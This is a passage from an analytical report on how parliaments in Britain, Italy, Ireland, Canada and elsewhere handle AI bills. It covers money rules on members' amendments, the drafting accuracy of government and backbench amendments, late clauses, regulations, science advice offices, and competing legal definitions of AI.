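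Governments that control the agenda do not necessarily give important bills too little time. *Beeinflussen Regierungen die parlamentarische Tagesordnung?* (in English, "Do governments influence the parliamentary agenda?") compares all plenary debates in two sessions each of the House of Commons and the German Bundestag, and finds no support for the idea that they do. Total hours do not show how much time each amendment gets, though. The British chatbot provisions got little, because they came to the Commons among 532 Lords amendments that MPs had to finish in one day.

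The opposition can do more if it holds committee posts. König, Lin and Silva (2023), in *Government dominance and the role of opposition in parliamentary democracies*, analysed about 7,400 government bills from Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. When an opposition party chaired the committee, a bill was more likely to attract amendments if the other opposition parties were likely to back the chair. The researchers measured whether anyone proposed amendments, not whether the amendments passed.

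A strong legislature may still give its individual members little say. In the US House of Representatives, party leaders have used the Rules Committee, which the Speaker controls, to steadily reduce the number and scope of amendments members can vote on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills*, which covers 2025. Members face these limits even though the United States has no British-style financial initiative and scores highest on Wehner's index, so abolishing the initiative would not by itself guarantee a vote on an AI amendment.

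### The case for financial initiative

The economic argument for the rule is that MPs can propose local projects paid for mostly by other constituencies. Suppose a British MP proposes a local AI research centre that costs £13 million and is worth £3 million to the MP's constituency. If the 650 constituencies share the cost equally, the MP's own voters pay only £20,000, so they gain from the centre even though it costs the country more than it is worth. If every MP gets one, the total cost is £8.45 billion, and each constituency pays £13 million for something worth £3 million.

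Members can make this worse by trading votes. Mattson and Strøm, in the same volume as Döring, describe the classic American example, in which a member from a farming district supports money for city transport in exchange for farm subsidies. Both measures pass, and total spending is higher than most members would have chosen.

They also describe the political scientist Keith Krehbiel's objection that a majority approves the committees' powers and members, so it has no reason to tolerate committees that regularly overspend against its wishes. In parliamentary systems, party discipline also protects the government, because its own MPs seldom vote for opposition spending. Financial initiative therefore matters most to a government without a majority, when opposition parties can combine to spend money without agreeing on how to raise it.

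There is some evidence that the rule restrains spending. Wehner (2006), in *Legislative institutions and fiscal policy*, tested several features of parliaments in 25 rich countries and found that only the legislature's power to amend the government's budget had a significant effect on public spending. This fits the theory, but the sample is small, and because the finding concerns amendments to whole budgets, we can learn little from it about a clause creating a regulator.

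The other argument is that voters can hold a government responsible for taxes and debt only if it chose what went into the budget. If the opposition could add programmes one by one, ministers could blame it for the total spending, and the opposition would never have to present its own budget.

### How well the case fits AI amendments

The first argument does not fit AI oversight well. The hypothetical inspectorate of 50 people would cost £5 million a year, or about £7,700 per constituency. Its benefits would be spread across the whole country, so an MP who proposed it would have no local reason to ignore the cost. The same is true of 20 experts for the Irish AI Office or the €2 million that Italian senators wanted for an observatory on AI at work.

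It fits AI subsidies better. The Italian proposal for a €500 million technology transfer fund would have given money to particular businesses and research projects, whose supporters would have gained far more than they paid. Grants for data centres can work the same way. A rule designed to control this kind of spending might reasonably treat a fund differently from a regulator, but the rules in Britain, France and Ireland generally do not.

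The argument about responsibility applies to small regulators too. Sixty clauses costing £5 million a year each would add £300 million a year, though every sponsor could truthfully call their proposal cheap. Regulators also tend to become permanent. But it isn't obvious that a government needs to block the clause to control total spending, since it could instead limit the money in each year's budget, as South Korea's executive can.

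The best reply to this is Acton Ayrton's complaint in 1866 that creating posts committed the House to paying for them. A government that refused to fund an AI inspectorate today would similarly be accused of ignoring the law. Whether that is a problem depends on whether ministers should be able to decline a duty quietly or have to defend the refusal every year.

### The democratic objection

The main objection to financial initiative is that it can remove a proposal before members vote on it, so voters never learn who supported it. The rule means government backbenchers don't have to vote publicly against an AI inspectorate, and it can prevent a minority government from losing such a vote.

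Ireland had a minority government from 2016. Kenny and Casey (2021) examined how it used money messages and the Attorney General's legal advice to oppose legislation, and why it kept so much of its control without a majority. The stalled bill on oil and gas licences dates from this period.

The government also has a stake in the disputes it decides. When ministers decline to move a money resolution, they protect both the public finances and their own policy, and nobody outside government has to judge which motive was stronger. They also do not have to publish a costing, so a legislator who thinks an existing budget could cover a new AI duty may never see the figures needed to prove it.

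Peers raised a similar complaint in March 2026 over a bill on pension contributions. According to Hansard, one objected that the government had sought to have every Lords amendment treated as a matter of financial privilege, which left the House unable to insist on them. That objection was probably aimed at the wrong people, because officials rather than ministers decide when privilege applies. The peer also objected that the government had not done the analysis needed to understand the bill's effects, and only the government could supply that information.

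A majority unhappy with the government's finances can remove the government or vote against its annual spending requests, as defenders of government control can point out. But these powers are of little use to a member who wants a few AI inspectors. Few legislators would bring down a government over £5 million, and the Commons last defeated a British government on its spending requests in 1921, over MPs' travel expenses.

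Rogers goes further in *Parliamentary Rules in Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design*, describing procedural manipulation as one of the least visible ways to erode democracy. That description is too strong for the AI cases. Ministers used old rules mostly as intended, and none of the governments changed a money rule to get its AI bill through. The warning is more useful for judging how the rules could be used in future, because a rule that requires a minister's consent gives the same power to a government with worse intentions.

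### Possible reforms

The mildest reform is to publish what a proposal would cost. South Korea requires an official cost estimate for bills that need spending, but its members could still propose an expensive AI law. Döring notes that in Greece a bill needed a report on its cost, but could proceed if the minister had not supplied the report within 15 days. A similar rule in Britain would have prevented the long wait over the constituencies bill.

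Estimates are more credible if the legislature has its own researchers. In 2003 the US Congress's budget office had about 230 staff, while the British, French, Irish and Italian parliaments had no such office in Wehner's data. Ireland and Italy have since created one. But the same data gives little reason to think researchers alone make a legislature more assertive. Six of the nine legislatures with a budget research office generally amended the government's budget, as did 19 of the 27 without one. An estimate would help a member argue for an AI regulator, but it would not make a barred amendment admissible.

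Another option is to give the decision to someone independent of the government, as Britain and France do through officials and an opposition committee chair. This protects members from partisan rulings, a protection Italian senators cannot be sure of. But even an impartial decision-maker has to apply the rule, and Article 40 bars a French deputy's proposal for an AI inspectorate. Requiring short written reasons for rulings might do more good with little extra work, because sponsors could then correct faults such as the missing sentence about unpaid members that held up two Italian amendments.

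The most far-reaching reforms let members vote on a costly amendment first. Japan's Diet already allows this if enough members ask, as does Italy's Senate on ordinary bills. Neither case is clear evidence of how this affects AI law, because Italy's AI bill fell under the stricter budget-linked procedure and no party in Japan used the option.

Among parliaments on the British model, New Zealand's has gone furthest in loosening government control over spending proposals. In 1996 it replaced the requirement for the Crown's recommendation with a financial veto. Members can propose spending, and the government can veto a bill or amendment only by certifying, with reasons, that it would have more than a minor effect on the public finances. Wehner's index doesn't reflect this difference, because it gives New Zealand and Britain the same score for amendment powers.

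In 2016 the finance minister, Bill English, vetoed an opposition member's bill to extend paid parental leave to 26 weeks, although it had majority support. The veto stopped the bill, but English had to issue it openly and defend it, and a Labour-led government made the change after the 2017 election. It is hard to say how much the new rule has increased members' influence in general. Malone, in *Who's the Boss?*, attributes the large shift in power between ministers and parliament to the proportional voting system, which New Zealand adopted in the same year as the rule and which made it difficult for one party to win a majority.

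Suppose an amendment to an AI bill created an inspectorate costing £5 million. That is less than a thousandth of one per cent of British public spending, which exceeds £1 trillion a year. Under New Zealand's rule, a British minister would struggle to certify that cost as more than minor, and would have to persuade MPs to vote against the inspectorate instead.

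## Whether government control makes AI laws more accurate

Ministers also defend their control of bills by arguing that government-drafted text works better. Lord Hanson used this argument against the chatbot offences Baroness Kidron proposed, and one of her clauses did contain a serious mistake. If government drafting makes AI laws more accurate, that is a benefit to weigh against legislators' loss of influence.

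### What counts as accurate

A law can be technically accurate and still be weak or unwise. Japan's AI Promotion Act leaves little room for error because it asks so little of companies. Four checks test only whether a text works:

- Its definitions cover the systems that legislators meant and leave out others. A reader can test this by applying the wording to real products.
- The people with duties can carry them out. The EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.
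- It fits other laws, using the same terms and correct references.
- Parliament seldom has to correct it after passing it.

Counting the corrections made to an AI law can be a misleading way to judge its accuracy. South Korea amended its AI Basic Act before the Act took effect, but mostly to add new policies. A mistake may also go uncorrected for years if nobody enforces the clause that contains it.

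### The case for central drafting

Government lawyers write legislation full-time and are responsible for the whole text, and other departments check their work. If a committee accepted amendments from three parties to one AI bill, and each amendment defined AI differently, a company might have to test its product under one clause but have no duty to label the product's output under the next. A single drafting office would probably notice the conflict.

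Ministers can also consult people who know the technology or have tried to apply the existing rules. Ofcom helped the government find the chatbot gap in the Online Safety Act. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tests advanced models, sometimes before their release. A backbencher can write to either organisation but has no right to the confidential information it receives from companies.

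Professional drafters still make mistakes. According to Westminster Brief, on 2 March 2026 the government moved 30 amendments to its own new offence on AI tools that generate child sexual abuse images, and four more to a related offence. The minister called them minor changes to make the offences clear and consistent across the UK. The number of changes suggests that the original drafting was poor, but the government found the faults before the bill became law and could be confident that Parliament would accept the corrections.

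An MP asked why Canada's justice department had left the number off a schedule in Bill C-27. Mark Schaan, a government official, answered that the department's drafters try to get a bill right at introduction, but that Parliament has often had to pass corrections later (openparliament.ca).

### Mistakes in members' amendments

There is little systematic evidence on how often non-government amendments contain drafting faults. The Westminster researchers recorded what happened to each amendment and how much it mattered, but did not assess how well it was drafted. The remaining evidence consists of individual examples, such as Kidron's reversed paragraph on companion chatbots.

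On 28 May 2025, two committees of Italy's Chamber of Deputies debated an opposition amendment defining "AI bias", the tendency of a system to produce unfair results because of its data or design. According to the minutes, Anna Ascani of the Democratic Party suggested calling it "hallucinations" if the majority wanted an Italian word. Hallucinations are false statements that a model makes up. A recruitment system can reject women unfairly without making anything up, so her wording would have described the wrong problem.

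Alessio Butti, speaking for the government, replied that the AI Act does not define bias and that scientists have not agreed on a definition. Giulia Pastorella, from another opposition party, pointed out that the Act still deals with bias, for example by letting providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to correct it. She suggested covering the subject elsewhere in the bill. The committees rejected the amendment, but the debate had produced a better version of the idea, which could not have happened if the chair had barred the amendment.

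Government supporters make mistakes too. The Senate's Justice Committee, which the governing parties controlled, suggested stopping professionals from using AI systems that did not comply with "Regolamento UE 1986/24" (Senato della Repubblica). The correct number for the AI Act is 2024/1689, which the committee gave earlier in the same opinion.

Legislators' access to drafting help varies. Canada's Parliament employs lawyers to write members' amendments. In the UK House of Commons, clerks advise MPs on whether an amendment is in order and can help with its wording, but backbenchers have no equivalent of the government's drafting office. The top ten MPs in the annual ballot for private members' bills can claim up to £200 towards drafting costs. Campaign groups, companies and trade associations often supply text instead, so the quality of an amendment can depend on whose interests it serves.

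### Corrections from outside

Central drafting did not prevent several conflicts between Italy's AI bill and EU law. The European Commission found more than the faulty definition of AI models. Its opinion of November 2024, which the Senate's committee on EU policy summarised, objected that the bill:

- required a visible "AI" label or an audio announcement on AI-generated content, which went beyond the AI Act
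- restricted professionals' use of AI systems that the AI Act does not treat as high-risk
- limited courts to a narrower range of AI uses than the AI Act allows
- required health care providers to tell patients about the benefits of AI and the logic of its decisions, which also went beyond the AI Act

The Commission could raise these points in time because EU rules required Italy to notify it of the draft. British parliamentary committees have also prompted corrections to government bills. On 25 February 2026 Lord Katz, a government whip, introduced changes to the delegated powers in the Crime and Policing Bill. He told the Lords that most of the changes followed recommendations from two Lords committees, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

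Sometimes the government drafts the solution to a problem that a member has raised. After Kidron tabled amendments on preserving a dead child's social media data, ministers agreed to speed up preservation. The government's version requires coroners to notify Ofcom within five working days of most deaths of children aged five or over, as Hanson and Levitt explained to the opposition. This arrangement can produce accurate law, but it needs time and a government that shares the member's aim.

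### Late amendments

The Lords spent 15 days on the Crime and Policing Bill in committee and six at report stage, but little of that time helped them scrutinise the chatbot power. Ministers tabled it on 2 March 2026, just over a year after the bill entered Parliament and after the Lords committee stage had ended. MPs had also finished their committee stage, when they can question witnesses about a bill's wording.

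The Hansard Society found that the clause allowed more than ministers said they wanted. Ministers had described a power to put existing online safety duties on AI providers, but the wording "includes" this use without limiting the power to it. Ministers could also use it to create new criminal offences, charge fees or give themselves further powers. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, noted that the offences could apply to users as well as providers. He thought it "unclear how Parliament is going to be able to exercise informed legislative choice" at such speed.

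While the bill was in the Lords, the government also added an offence of supplying AI tools that create fake nude images, according to the House of Commons Library (2026).

Ministers added another technical duty even later. A peer had proposed in committee that platforms should remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of a report. The Prime Minister announced such a duty on 19 February. Lord Hanson sent the clauses to the opposition on 20 March, five days before the bill's last stage in the Lords (Hanson, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

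The peer welcomed the clauses' coverage of duplicate images and search results, but said that the government had done "the bare minimum" (Hansard). She also complained that the House could not consider the clauses together with her proposals on hashing, which gives each image a digital fingerprint so that platforms can recognise copies. The government left some requirements for reporting an image to be set by regulations under the negative procedure (UK government).

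Late amendments also occur in bills on other subjects. *Levelling-up and Regeneration Bill* (2023), a House of Lords committee report on delegated powers, examined a water pollution amendment that ministers tabled seven weeks after report stage began. The amendment would have let ministers change the effect of environmental law by regulation. Peers voted it down the following month.

### Technical detail left to regulations

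According to the Hansard Society, the Cabinet Office advises departments that the more significant a legal change, the stronger the case for putting it in an Act, and that a lack of time to develop policy is unlikely to justify a delegated power. Yet Hanson and Levitt gave lack of time as a reason for leaving the design of a child cruelty register to regulations, saying that the bill's remaining timetable did not allow full consultation.

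Regulations can still be more accurate than a hurried clause. The consultation on the chatbot power gives companies, researchers and charities seven weeks to comment. Nobody outside Parliament had that long when the clause appeared. If they point out that a proposed definition misses AI agents, officials can change the definition before the regulations reach Parliament.

Parliament has less chance to find mistakes in regulations because members cannot amend them. In the Lords on 18 March 2026, a crossbencher complained that departments often supply no useful explanation of regulations and no impact assessment. He was unimpressed by several recent instruments under the Online Safety Act, according to Hansard. In Hansard's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]*, a minister defended the government's record, pointing to new guidance and better training for civil servants.

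Debate in Parliament may not make up for poor explanations. *Living on a prayer (motion)* (Vangimalla and West, 2022) looked at the length of debates on regulations, and its data suggests that members scrutinise regulations more meaningfully when they choose to debate them than when they must. The chatbot regulations must be debated because both Houses have to approve them.

Courts can also strike down regulations that go beyond the power in the Act. This may correct a mistake, but a company's challenge can leave users without protection while the case is heard. The Hansard Society suggests an earlier check by a new Commons committee, which would take evidence on important regulations. MPs could make their approval conditional on specific changes.

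### Scientific advice for legislators

Several parliaments have an office that explains science and technology to members.

| Office | Who runs it | Capacity | AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), UK | Parliamentary staff | 13 permanent staff, eight of them on research | Briefings on employment (December 2025) and cyber resilience (June 2026) |
| Office of Technology Assessment (TAB), Germany | A research institute under contract | About 12 projects every 18 months | A study of ChatGPT's consequences for education |
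| Parliamentary office for scientific and technological assessment (OPECST), France | Members of both chambers | 18 deputies and 18 senators, with a small staff | A report on generative AI (November 2024) |

POST's eight researchers cover every science, and about 30 doctoral students a year help them for three months each. An academic specialising in AI also works in Parliament three days a week (Bennett, 2026, *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*). Academics in such roles can help write briefings on bills.

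Bennett, who runs POST, says a major briefing takes three to six months, but the chatbot power reached MPs six weeks after ministers published it. POST also produces shorter "rapid responses", such as the one on cyber resilience, but only on subjects that members or staff have anticipated. The House of Commons Library works faster and wrote a guide to the Lords amendments before MPs debated them.

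In Germany's parliament, committees and party groups submit 40 to 50 topics for scientific advice in each round, and the research committee chooses among them by consensus (Grunwald, 2026, *Science Advice to Parliaments*). This unusual process protects the independence of the advice because the governing majority cannot simply reject the opposition's topics. TAB, the parliament's technology assessment office, is also experimenting with generative AI in its own research (Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*).

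In the United States, Congress created the first such office in 1972 to rely less on the executive's experts. The new Republican majority closed it in 1995, and some of its work later moved to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

These offices explain technology but do not write amendments. A POST researcher could have explained the difference between bias and hallucination in an hour, but catching the error in Kidron's reversed paragraph needed a lawyer, or perhaps just a careful reader. AI tools that compare a clause with its stated purpose could now catch many such errors at little expense.

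### Three definitions, two programs

Applying different definitions of AI to the same software shows which errors each definition would cause. Two examples are a bank program that follows a programmer's rule to refuse any loan above four times the applicant's income, and a chatbot built on a language model.

The EU's AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce their output. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the main text, excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written. Canada's June 2022 bill covered systems that process data "related to human activities", using machine learning "or another technique". The Italian Senate's Justice Committee described AI in its opinion as an automated system designed to simulate human intelligence, though it did not propose a definition.

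| Wording | Loan program | Chatbot | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not covered | Covered | Disputes over complex rule-based systems |
| Canada, June 2022 | Covered | Covered | Includes ordinary software |
| Italian Justice Committee, November 2024 | Arguable | Probably covered, but open to dispute | Depends on what the designer intended |

Under the Canadian wording, "another technique" could mean almost any program. The bill limited its main duties to high-impact systems, but it did not define those either. The phrase about human activities made the definition too narrow in another respect. It might have excluded a language model trained on genetic sequences instead of human writing, although such a model could help someone design a dangerous virus. The government's amendments of November 2023 dropped both phrases and based the definition on inference, as the EU does.

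The Italian committee's wording leaves room to argue about a system's purpose. A bank could say that its loan program applies a formula and does not simulate a person, and a chatbot company could say that its model only predicts text. Yet ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist with keyword rules and stock replies, would clearly count as AI.

Even the EU definition of AI is hard to apply to some rule-based systems. These draw conclusions from thousands of coded facts, which the recitals treat as a form of inference. Lawyers could disagree about whether the definition covers tax-advice software built this way.

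The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system using a list of techniques that included ordinary statistical methods, so it risked covering a lot of conventional software. The European Parliament and the member states' governments replaced the list during negotiations. Italy's government copied the improved definition into its own bill, where it classified both programs correctly. But a copy does not change when the EU amends the original, so the Senate was right to replace it with a reference to the EU's definition.

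### Which errors procedure explains

New technology explains some of the faults. Canada's bill, introduced before ChatGPT, had no rules for general-purpose AI. Scientists also disagreed about bias, which would have been a problem for any drafter no matter how much time Parliament had.

But the novelty of AI does not explain why Canada left "high-impact system" undefined in its bill. The EU had published its list of high-risk uses 14 months earlier, and the government could have adopted or rejected that model. Novelty also does not fully explain the gap in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. Parliament designed the Act around older services, but it became law in October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release.

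Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, blames procedure for a later fault. She told Tech Policy Press that the chatbot power had to concern illegal activity to fit a crime bill, although chatbots also cause addiction and harm mental health, and called the result "a partial solution". The bill's scope probably influenced the government's text but did not determine it, since Kidron's amendments to the same bill covered some legal material that harms children, and ministers had chosen which bill to use.

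Money rules have less effect on accuracy, because correcting a definition or a reference costs nothing. The exception is when a bill gives a public body a duty it lacks the staff to carry out, as Italian senators found with the observatory on AI at work.
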